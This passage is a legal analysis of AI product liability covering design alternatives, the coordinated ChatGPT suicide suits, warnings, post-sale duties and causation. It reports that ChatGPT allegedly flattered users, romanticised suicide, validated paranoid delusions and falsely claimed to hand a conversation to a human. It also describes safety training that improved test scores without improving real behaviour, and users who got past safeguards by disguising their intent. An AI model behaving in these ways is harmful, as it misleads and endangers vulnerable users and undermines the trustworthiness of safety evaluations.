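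Under *Barker*, juries weigh considerations including how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had, but they don't usually work through a table like the one above. Companies also have reason to be wary of doing the arithmetic themselves. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after the jury had heard that Ford's managers knew of inexpensive improvements and did not make them. Even so, *AI Product Liability* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, advises AI companies to keep records of their tests and safety trade-offs, because a company without them will struggle to explain why its choices were reasonable at the time. This seems good advice for companies whose choices were reasonable,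 though such records could also help a plaintiff show that a choice was unreasonable.

### What a claimant can propose

A claimant can attack the design of a trained model at several points, and each proposal needs its own evidence.

| Alternative | What the claimant needs to show |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A model trained without certain material is less dangerous and still does its other work well |
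| Different rewards | Scoring replies differently in training reduces the harmful behaviour in real use, not just on a test |
| Output checks | The check catches the harmful answer and blocks few good ones |
| Age checks | The check would have identified this user as a child, at an acceptable cost to adults |
| Ending a conversation | Stopping would have been safer for this user, without making things worse for others in similar trouble |
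| Keeping an older model | The older model was safer in this respect and not more dangerous in others |

The National Law Review suggests that AI products may not fit the usual arguments about alternative designs, because nobody can link a particular output to the programming that produced it. But a claimant can do without that link by comparing two versions of a model that differ in one respect and counting the dangerous answers from each.

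Getting two versions to compare is the hard part. An expert can add an output check to the pharmacy app without changing the model's weights, and can test an older model if someone has kept a copy. But filtering the training data or changing the rewards requires more training, and usually only the developer can afford to repeat the original run.

Developers sometimes publish such comparisons. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

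A business whose systems were broken into with the help of a rival model could cite this result to show that a developer can filter its training data and still release a strong model. The business would find it much harder to show that filtering would have prevented the break-in, since the filtered model still passed four-fifths of the test. The test also measures a skill that criminals use to attack systems and security staff use to find weaknesses in their own, so the 9.5-point drop belongs on both sides of the inequality, partly as harm avoided and partly as usefulness lost. A court would have to know who uses the model and how much the lost ability would have mattered to each group.

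Filtering has one advantage over an output check when the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot later did. Someone who downloads the model can delete a separate check, but would have to train the model further to add the knowledge that filtering kept out.

A model trained with different rewards or fine-tuning examples may do better on a test without doing better in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older versions of the company's Claude models. One of their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas and recorded whether it misbehaved. When they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about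 zero even though the training material looked quite different from the test. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

This could be a problem for an expert who fine-tunes the pharmacy app on a hundred methotrexate questions, gets a perfect score on a hundred similar ones, and tells the jury that a safer design was available. The app may still give the daily schedule when a user mentions methotrexate halfway through a long conversation about something else. The expert would have to test the new version on questions unlike its training examples, including the exact conversation that led to the patient's injury.

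A narrow fix may still be enough for the claimant. The patient has to show that the alternative would have prevented this injury, not that it would have reduced the app's errors in general. According to the Third Restatement's commentary, however, the alternative must not introduce equal or greater dangers. If the extra training made the app reliable about methotrexate but slightly worse about insulin, the companies could defend the original design. Developers can also defend it by showing that the training that caused the error in the patient's case made thousands of other answers safer.

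*Teaching Claude Why* also undermines the common defence that a model passed a safety test. If the developer trained the model on cases resembling the test, passing it does not show that the model is safe in the situations its users face.

### What the ChatGPT cases allege

The main attempt so far to prove a design defect in a general-purpose chatbot is a group of twelve California suits, which the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026 as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The petition for coordination described eight of them, all concerning ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and deaths or injuries in or after April 2025. The claimants object to ChatGPT's human mannerisms, its readiness to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy), its tendency to prolong conversations, its round-the-clock availability, and its memory, which stored intimate details. In one of the eight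 cases, Jacob Irwin's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic".

Round-the-clock availability is hard to call a defect because it also benefits nearly everyone who uses the product. The claims about how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users are more specific, and the Raines develop them furthest. They plead both tests for a design defect and take most of their proposed alternative designs from OpenAI's past practice.

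The Raines argue that a refusal rule must have been feasible, because OpenAI had used one for almost two years. According to them, OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the subjects ChatGPT should refuse to discuss, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. In it, the company instructed the model to let users feel heard in conversations about mental health, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care.

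This is a good way to prove feasibility, but it does not show how often the older models refused in conversations like those the Raines' son had. The guidelines that the Raines reproduce covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not include every conversation in which someone admits to feeling suicidal. The guidelines' wording also suggests that OpenAI wrote them for the people who prepared or graded example answers. If so, they made refusals more likely but did not guarantee them. The Raines need to know the actual refusal rate, which only tests or old records can establish. Their complaint is also inconsistent about when the refusal rule ended, giving May 2024 in some places and February 2025 in another.

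The Raines' evidence about output checks is stronger. They allege that OpenAI's separate system for detecting harmful content flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing then ended the conversation or alerted a person. They add that ChatGPT did automatically block requests for copyrighted material.

They also cite an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" for the detection system, but the cost side of the inequality depends on the rate of false alarms, which that figure doesn't give. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, it would raise 20,000 false alarms in every ten million, many of them about novels, song lyrics and homework. However, OpenAI could have intervened only after several flags. A threshold of, say, ten high-confidence flags would have covered Adam and very few people writing an essay on *Hamlet*. On the facts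 the Raines allege, this is their most convincing alternative, because it targets the users in most danger and has little effect on the others.

It is less clear whether stepping in should mean *ending* the conversation. The Raines cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal message by saying it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. The Model Spec took a different approach, and OpenAI could argue that an abrupt refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in an interview that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. That number gives an idea of how many people the design choice affects, but it is not evidence of whether ChatGPT made their deaths more or less likely, or of how many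 others ChatGPT helped.

Altman has also given some evidence of lost usefulness. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The Raines quote the post as proof of OpenAI's priorities and deny that the company ever made ChatGPT restrictive. OpenAI could use the post to show that safety measures make the product less useful. But Altman also announced that new tools would let the company safely relax most of the restrictions, which suggests that the loss of usefulness was shrinking.

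The Raines also want age checks. Of the eight people in the petition, only Adam and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, were minors, so an age check could not have helped the other six. One of the six, Zane Shamblin, was 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself and then romanticised suicide during a four-hour conversation before he died. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* quotes the words "you did good" from one of its last replies to him.

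According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the Shamblins also plead both tests. The safer designs they propose include refusing or ending conversations about self-harm, escalating properly in a crisis, and applying the safeguards OpenAI already used elsewhere. They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no handoff took place. If that is true, it is the easiest of all these defects to prove under the risk-utility test, because OpenAI could have removed the message or connected the user to a real person, and removing a false promise of help would not deprive users of anything useful.

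### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its response to the Raines blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. OpenAI's terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to support more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by disguising his intentions. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that people in his life ignored his repeated cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively.

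Most of this concerns causation rather than design, but the 100 referrals are relevant to both. They support OpenAI's argument that it had built a reasonable safeguard, and a jury might accept that a product which recommends help 100 times is not defective. But they also suggest that the system had detected the danger, so the Raines can argue that doing more would have required no new technology. The argument about disguised intentions has a similar weakness, because a teenager who claims to be asking for a story is a foreseeable user, and a court would have to consider whether a stronger safeguard was feasible.

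On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, which they quote, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The Raines infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. If they are right, the problem from *Teaching Claude Why* occurred in a commercial product, because GPT-4o passed tests that did not resemble the conversations in which people were at risk.

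OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, had introduced parental controls that send parents safety notifications, and was about to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures make it hard to argue that the alternatives are impossible now. The claimants still have to show that the alternatives were feasible when GPT-4o was in use, although simulating a long conversation was not a new idea in 2024.

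### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it conspicuously flattering, and began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and its other results looked good, so it released the update.

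This is useful evidence for the claimants that two of the alternatives in the table above, different rewards and an older model, were feasible. OpenAI identified a training choice that probably made its model more sycophantic, and it could return hundreds of millions of users to an earlier version in a few days.

OpenAI has good replies. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so he never used it. The version that OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, and the claimants consider that version defective too. People injured later in 2025, including Shamblin, were using the product after the company had made it less sycophantic. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy from an unusually high level, but not that it could have reduced it much further without making the model worse in other ways. A flattering tone is also a different fault from continuing a conversation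 about suicide.

Federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because that might discourage repairs. They do allow it as proof that the repair was feasible, if the company disputes this. California's rule is more generous to claimants. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court let the claimant in a strict liability case tell the jury that the manufacturer had later changed the metal in a gearbox. The Raines could therefore probably mention the withdrawal, but OpenAI's internal measurements of sycophancy in each version of GPT-4o would help them more.

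### The stage the cases have reached

Whether the claimants get those measurements depends on discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines opposed it. The February order paused all of them until a new judge took over. In August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now a defendant as well. No ruling has been reported on whether GPT-4o's design was defective.

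Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI, many of which repeat accusations that states had recently settled with Meta.

The California claimants' lawyers expect that preparing the original eight cases for trial will require questioning at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and examining terabytes of records. Families suing over the same model can share the cost. The methotrexate patient, who has one hospital bill and a month's lost wages to recover, could not pay for even a small part of this work alone, and would do better to rely on the check that hospitals already use.

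## Warnings and updates after release

The methotrexate patient can also argue that the companies should have warned users that the app gets this drug wrong. A warning claim is usually cheaper to prepare than a design claim because the patient's lawyer has to propose only the text of a warning instead of a redesigned model. To show a warning defect, the patient has to prove that the companies knew or should have known of the risk, that what they told users was inadequate, and that a better warning would have changed what happened.

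It is often hard to prove what an injured person would have done if the warning had been different. According to *Are My Warnings Enough?* (Jacobson, 2022), courts in some states therefore apply a "heeding presumption": once the claimant shows that a warning was inadequate, they presume that the claimant would have followed an adequate one. The methotrexate patient hardly needs this presumption, because someone who has just read that people with arthritis take the drug once a week is unlikely to take it every day.

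### Whether "AI can make mistakes" is enough

If the app prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, the companies could argue that even this warning was unnecessary, because the Third Restatement, as summarized by Reed Smith (1998), doesn't require makers to warn of obvious or generally known risks. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how a court describes the risk. Nearly everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, so the argument is weaker if the court defines the risk as this app occasionally saying to take a weekly drug daily, which few people know about.

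Courts have also expected warnings to convey how serious a danger is. Judge Lally-Green of the Pennsylvania Superior Court describes *Berkebile v. Brantly Helicopter* (1975), a suit over a pilot's death. The state's Supreme Court said a jury should decide whether the flight manual and a cockpit placard had made clear that a pilot who loses power must react almost instantly. The patient would not learn anything about bone marrow from a warning that "AI can make mistakes."

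Users also can't tell from a general notice which answers to distrust. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a medical study in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If both had read the same notice, neither would have had more reason than the other to doubt the answer. They could have checked every answer with a doctor, but that would have removed most of the reason to use the chatbot.

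The position of a warning matters too. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the federal district court for New Hampshire, a man fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its only warning about riding there on the dashboard, where a passenger on the back would not see it. The pharmacy app's statement that it does not give medical advice has the same problem, because it is in the terms of use, not in the answer the patient was reading.

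Advertising can also undo a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court let a jury find that a drug company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that its printed warnings lost their effect. Florida similarly alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encourage people to manage their healthcare with ChatGPT without mentioning that it can be wrong.

### Warnings for uses nobody listed

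A maker's duty to warn covers every reasonably foreseeable use, including unintended ones. The warnings for a kettle fit in a leaflet, but a general-purpose model would need warnings on subjects as varied as drugs, wiring, tax and mushrooms, and a leaflet covering them all would be too long for people to read.

But an app, unlike a kettle, can limit a warning to the situations where it is relevant. On the invented figures used earlier, a notice under every answer would accompany an error only once in 10,000 times, so users would soon stop reading it. A notice shown only with questions about methotrexate would appear about 5,000 times a year and accompany about twenty errors, or one in 250. The notice could also give the correct dosing schedule.

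James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Third Restatement, have proposed requiring claimants to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a review of legal scholarship. The methotrexate patient could do this easily, but it would be harder for a family alleging that a chatbot slowly became their child's only confidant. It is unclear when the warning should appear or what a lonely teenager would do after reading it.

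Being able to target warnings also makes them a weaker defence. If the app can recognise a question about methotrexate and display the right schedule beside a wrong answer, it can probably withhold the wrong answer. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed through design. For errors the companies can detect, a good warning claim therefore tends to become a design claim. Warnings matter more for dangers the companies know about but cannot yet remove.

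### What the companies knew or could have known

Most states require a maker to warn only of risks that were known or knowable when it sold the product, a rule called the state-of-the-art limit. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed asbestos manufacturers to argue that nobody could have known of the danger given the best scientific knowledge of the time. The test does not depend on what other companies in the industry usually did.

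This limit works oddly for AI models. It took decades of medical research to discover that asbestos causes cancer, but anyone can discover the methotrexate error by typing the question a few thousand times. In that sense almost every wrong answer is knowable before release. No company can type every question, though, so a court would have to ask which ones a reasonable company would have tried. A pharmacy app's maker should certainly have tried the methotrexate question, but the developer of the underlying model has a better excuse for missing it.

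Some abilities are harder to anticipate. Suppose users discover, six months after release, that the app will read photographs of handwritten prescriptions, which neither company had intended or tested, and that it often misreads them. The companies may have had no duty to warn about this at release, but they can't claim ignorance once users complain.

Developers often publish reports of their pre-release tests. A claimant can easily prove that the developer knew of any danger described in such a report. The report might also count as a warning to an app maker, whose engineers can be expected to read it, but not to a patient. Internal documents can also help prove what a developer knew. The Garcia order recounts an allegation that Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" of language models. The order quotes that worry from a research paper published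 in 2021, so any developer could have known of the risk, not just Google.

A manufacturer can also learn of a danger from outside the company. In *Jenks*, the claimants relied on a national database of injuries and on a letter that Textron had received three years before the accident. In the letter, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its golf cars. A Textron lawyer asked for details but apparently told nobody else at the company. The federal district court in New Hampshire also cited an earlier case in which the state's highest court agreed that other lawsuits can be relevant to what a manufacturer knew. The many suits against OpenAI may therefore help later claimants show what the company knew, even if the first ones fail.

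Evidence of what a company knew has to concern the particular risk at issue. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman knew that ChatGPT could cause harm, including human extinction. But a general fear about AI is weak evidence that the company knew ChatGPT might encourage self-harm. The state's allegation that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists urged is more useful, if the documents show which dangers the scientists had in mind.

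Using test reports this way gives companies some reason to test less. The "should have known" standard partly offsets this, because a company that avoids an obvious test can still be liable. But the standard gives companies little reason to run the unusual tests that find unexpected failures.

### The duty to warn after a sale

American courts normally judge a product as it was when it left the seller. In 1964 the Frick Company sold an industrial freezer to a food manufacturer. Some twenty years later, freezer makers began adding devices that reduced the risk of dangerous pressure surges, but Frick did not tell its old customers about them. A valve on the 1964 freezer eventually burst, and an employee, Angela DeSantis, died after inhaling ammonia. It was too late for her mother to bring claims over the original sale, so she argued that Frick should have told customers about the new devices.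 In *DeSantis v. Frick* (1999), the court ruled against her.

DeSantis's mother had relied on section 10 of the Third Restatement, which creates a narrow duty to warn after a sale. A seller can be liable for failing to warn if a reasonable seller would have warned, even if the product had no defect when sold. A claimant must satisfy all four of the section's conditions. The Pennsylvania court refused to adopt it, partly because it would remove the requirement of a defect at the time of sale. The federal judge in *Jenks* predicted that New Hampshire would adopt it and cited decisions from many other places that recognise a duty of this kind. New Jersey has written a version into its product liability statute, as Riker's *After The Sale* explains.

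Manufacturers dislike the duty because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski calling it "timeless" and a "monster duty". A company may have to trace people who bought a machine decades ago and have since sold it. The four conditions are meant to keep the duty manageable, but they are much easier to meet for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

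| Condition in section 10 | Kettle | Published weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller knows or should know of a substantial risk | From complaints and injury statistics | From users and researchers | From these and from stored conversations |
| The seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it | Only if they registered the kettle | Rarely | Usually, through their accounts |
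| A warning can reach them, and they can act on it | By post or email, if the address is current | Through a notice on the download page | On screen, before the next answer |
| The risk justifies the burden of warning | Often not, for a small risk | Often, though few people may see the notice | Usually, because a message costs little |

### Whether control creates a duty to update

Section 10 requires a seller to warn about a product but not to repair it. Under section 11, a seller does not have to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller begins one voluntarily. Read literally, these rules would let a developer warn that its model gives wrong doses without fixing the error, even though the developer could fix it centrally for every user.

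The better argument for a duty to update is that the developer is still supplying the product. Suppose one patient subscribed to the pharmacy app in January and another in May, and both ask about methotrexate on the same afternoon. The ordinary rule lets a court judge the second patient's app by what the companies knew in May. Judging the first patient's app by what the companies knew in January would be strange, since both patients are using the same weights. Similarly, an electric utility that sends a dangerous surge into a house can't defend itself by showing that the current was safe when the customer signed up.

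We think courts should accept this argument. The Directive already accounts for a maker's continuing control over software, but American product law has no equivalent general rule. Calling the model a service would not remove the problem for developers, since a company must take reasonable care each time it provides a service.

A duty to update would have to account for the harm updates can cause. The pharmacy app's maker may have spent weeks testing one version of the model, and an unannounced replacement could make those tests worthless. Retraining can also make other answers worse. A reasonable developer might therefore warn app makers at once, add a narrow filter within days, and change the weights only after testing the new version.

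When an update creates a danger, courts should treat the changed model as a new product, at least for that danger. A carmaker that redesigns the brakes for next year's model is in a similar position, except that drivers can keep the old car, while users of a hosted model may get the new version without choosing it. Someone harmed by the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, should be able to rely on what OpenAI knew on the day it released the update, including its testers' doubts. A danger that the update did not change is different, because the company may have known about it for much longer.

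Without a duty to fix known dangers, this rule would discourage companies from fixing them, because a company would risk new liability by changing a model but not by leaving a dangerous one unchanged.

### Deception and defect in the states' suits

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over some of the same failures, but mostly on a different legal theory. Florida filed the broadest suit, against OpenAI and Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's website describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind".

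Several of the ten counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. For the deception count, the state must show a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state cites OpenAI's claims about safety, reliability and testing, and ChatGPT's use of emotional language as if it were human. The Act covers services and intangible things as well as goods, so arguing that ChatGPT is not a product does not help OpenAI here. Wilful violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 each.

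Two other counts allege strict liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. Against both, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and Florida also has to prove that a defect caused harm. Unusually, these counts seek damages for the state and the general public, whereas strict liability normally compensates a particular person the product injured. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence without prompting, or that teenagers might become addicted to it. The complaint also alleges that the failure to warn was negligent, deceptive and unconscionable, so the state could lose the strict liability count and still win on the same facts.

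In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The state wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as undecided in mid-November.

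The eight suits of 14 October 2026 came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix identify the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, followed by collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states invoke consumer protection laws, and Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, reports that Nebraska also relies on a statute about designing online services for children. That law regulates design directly, but it is not product liability. (California's suit of November 2026 concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents.)

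OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These measures are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI called it safe before introducing them.

A company can often address a deception claim by changing what it says. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe and described its failures plainly, the states would have a much weaker deception claim, even if the model stayed the same. Those changes would not affect a claim about the model's design, so the states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT itself. Xinhua reports that some want limits on self-improving models.

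### An error in March and an injury in May

Suppose the pharmacy app went on sale in January. In March, a pharmacist tells the developer that the app told a customer to take methotrexate daily. The developer's engineers ask the app the customer's question a thousand times, get four wrong answers, and file the result without acting on it. The patient asks the app the same question in May.

If the injury had happened in February, the developer could have said that it didn't know about the error and had no reason to test for it. By May it has its own test result showing the error. It also knows which company runs the app, and emailing that company would cost almost nothing. Using the earlier figures, if the developer stays silent for two months, about three patients will read "once daily", at an expected cost of about $33,000. If the state recognises section 10, the patient has a strong case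 under it.

The patient could have a claim even in Pennsylvania, because the app made this error from the day it went on sale. In *Walton v. Avco* (1992), which Lally-Green contrasts with the freezer case, an engine maker learned after a sale that its oil pumps were defective. It told the helicopter's manufacturer, Hughes, which failed to tell the owner or the authorised service centres. A mechanic later overhauled the engine without repairing the pump, and two people died in a crash. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that Hughes had a duty to pass the warning on. If the developer had written to the app maker in March and the app maker had done nothing, it would be in the same position as Hughes.

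The result might be different if the developer had learned in March only that a rival had invented a better way to check doses. Under section 10, the patient could still argue that a reasonable company would have told its customers. A Pennsylvania court that considered the app sound when sold would probably reject a claim based only on the newer technology, as one did in the freezer case. But if courts judge a hosted app as it was on the day of use, the patient can present the rival's method as a reasonable alternative design available in May.

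Unlike a kettle company, the app maker could also have searched its users' conversations, if it keeps them, for the words "once daily" in answers about methotrexate and contacted the people who had received that advice. Searching health questions raises privacy concerns, though a narrow automated search would limit them. If the app maker had run this search every day from March onward, it could have reached the patient after one or two tablets instead of seven.

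## Causation, misuse and recoverable losses

Even with a proven defect, the methotrexate patient can recover damages only if the defect caused the injury and product liability covers that kind of loss. American courts ask two questions about causation. The first, factual cause, is whether the injury would have happened without the defect. The second, legal cause (often called proximate cause), is how far along a chain of events the maker should be held responsible.

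### What would have happened otherwise

Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test, under which a defect caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The patient has to show that the daily schedule came from the app, and that they would have taken the tablets weekly if the app had not been defective. Both are fairly easy to show here, because the label's only instruction was "take as directed" and the patient had no other schedule to follow. The Florida pastor whose suit Law360 reports has a harder task, because he has to prove that he would have seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT's advice and that earlier treatment would have prevented his embolism.

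Applied literally, the but-for test makes causation too easy to prove when a product's answers are partly random. If the patient had asked a second later, the same faulty app would almost certainly have given the weekly schedule. Almost any change to the app, even a useless one, would therefore probably have prevented the injury just by triggering a new random draw.

The better question is how much the proposed design would have lowered the risk. A design that cuts the error rate from four in a thousand to one would prevent three of every four injuries, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented this patient's, which is enough in a civil court. A design that cuts the rate only to three in a thousand gives a 25% chance, so the patient would lose even if the improvement was cheap. Courts already reason this way about drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held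 that families relying on statistics to blame the drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk.

Legal cause depends largely on foreseeability. Under the Third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Bone marrow poisoning meets this test because it is the risk that makes a wrong methotrexate schedule dangerous. If the patient had instead slipped on a wet floor while visiting the app maker's office to complain, the company would not be liable, even though the error would be a but-for cause of the fall.

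### Replaying the conversation

The patient also has to prove what the app displayed. A screenshot would be enough, but without one, the only record may be on the companies' servers. The patient's expert will then want to replay the conversation to learn how often the error occurs and what would prevent it.

If a model answers a question wrongly four times in a thousand, an expert who asks it a hundred times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no error. The expert would need roughly 750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A company's statement that it could not reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence unless the company says how many times it tried.

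Long conversations are harder to replay because each user message responds to the model's last reply. If the second reply comes out differently, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer makes sense. An expert can avoid this by loading everything before the harmful reply and generating only that reply, repeatedly. But this requires the complete log, including the system prompt and anything the app had stored about the user, as well as the same version of the model. Since OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, the California claimants need the company's stored copy.

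According to The Decoder, METR (an independent organisation that evaluates AI models) says outsiders investigating an AI system's misbehaviour should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

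A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the relevant evidence. Under the federal rules, however, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that retired a model on schedule, before anyone complained, would normally be safe. (The Directive responds to such problems with presumptions of causation.)

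### The Florida State University shooting

In many of the current lawsuits, a person's act, sometimes a crime, came between the chatbot's words and the injury. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded at least five others. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT identified guns from photographs Ikner had uploaded and explained how to use them. Shortly before the attack, it allegedly explained how to load a shotgun. Prosecutors also say ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims, according to Fortune (2026).

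Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have alerted any thinking person, and that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise such a threat. In her view, ChatGPT should have refused to continue and flagged the conversations for human review.

A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). By October there were three suits. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In an earlier motion, it argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it moved to dismiss all three suits, adding that chatbots are not liable for "the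 criminal use of factual information", in Law360's summary. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on these motions has been reported.

Factual cause is difficult for Joshi to prove. According to her own complaint, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun. The shotgun instructions, perhaps her most shocking allegation, may therefore not have caused any deaths. The prosecutors' account would help her more if it is true, because Chabba might not have been there at another hour or in another building. Her argument about human review depends on more steps. The system would have had to flag the conversations, an employee would have had to read them in time, and the police would have had to act before noon that day.

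OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is stronger against the claim that it should have called the police about Ikner than against a design claim. Whether it should have called the police depends partly on what it knew about him, but a design claim requires only that it could foresee *some* users planning violence, which it plainly could. OpenAI also had the conversations on its servers, so what it could have known depends on how closely a reasonable company would monitor them.

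The argument about factual information is persuasive for any single answer, since a gun's printed manual contains much of the same material. But a manual is the same for every reader and has no record of what else the reader has asked. The closest precedent for publishers is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue over a murder manual that a hired killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and nobody has shown similar intent by OpenAI.

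### A murder and a suicide in Connecticut

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. Both estates sued OpenAI in December 2025. Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued in a California state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, sued in the federal court in San Francisco. According to the lawsuits, Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which confirmed his beliefs that his family was spying on him and that his mother was trying to kill him.

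OpenAI asked the federal court in March 2026 to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the similar state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, so both cases can proceed at the same time. Seeborg did not consider whether ChatGPT caused either death.

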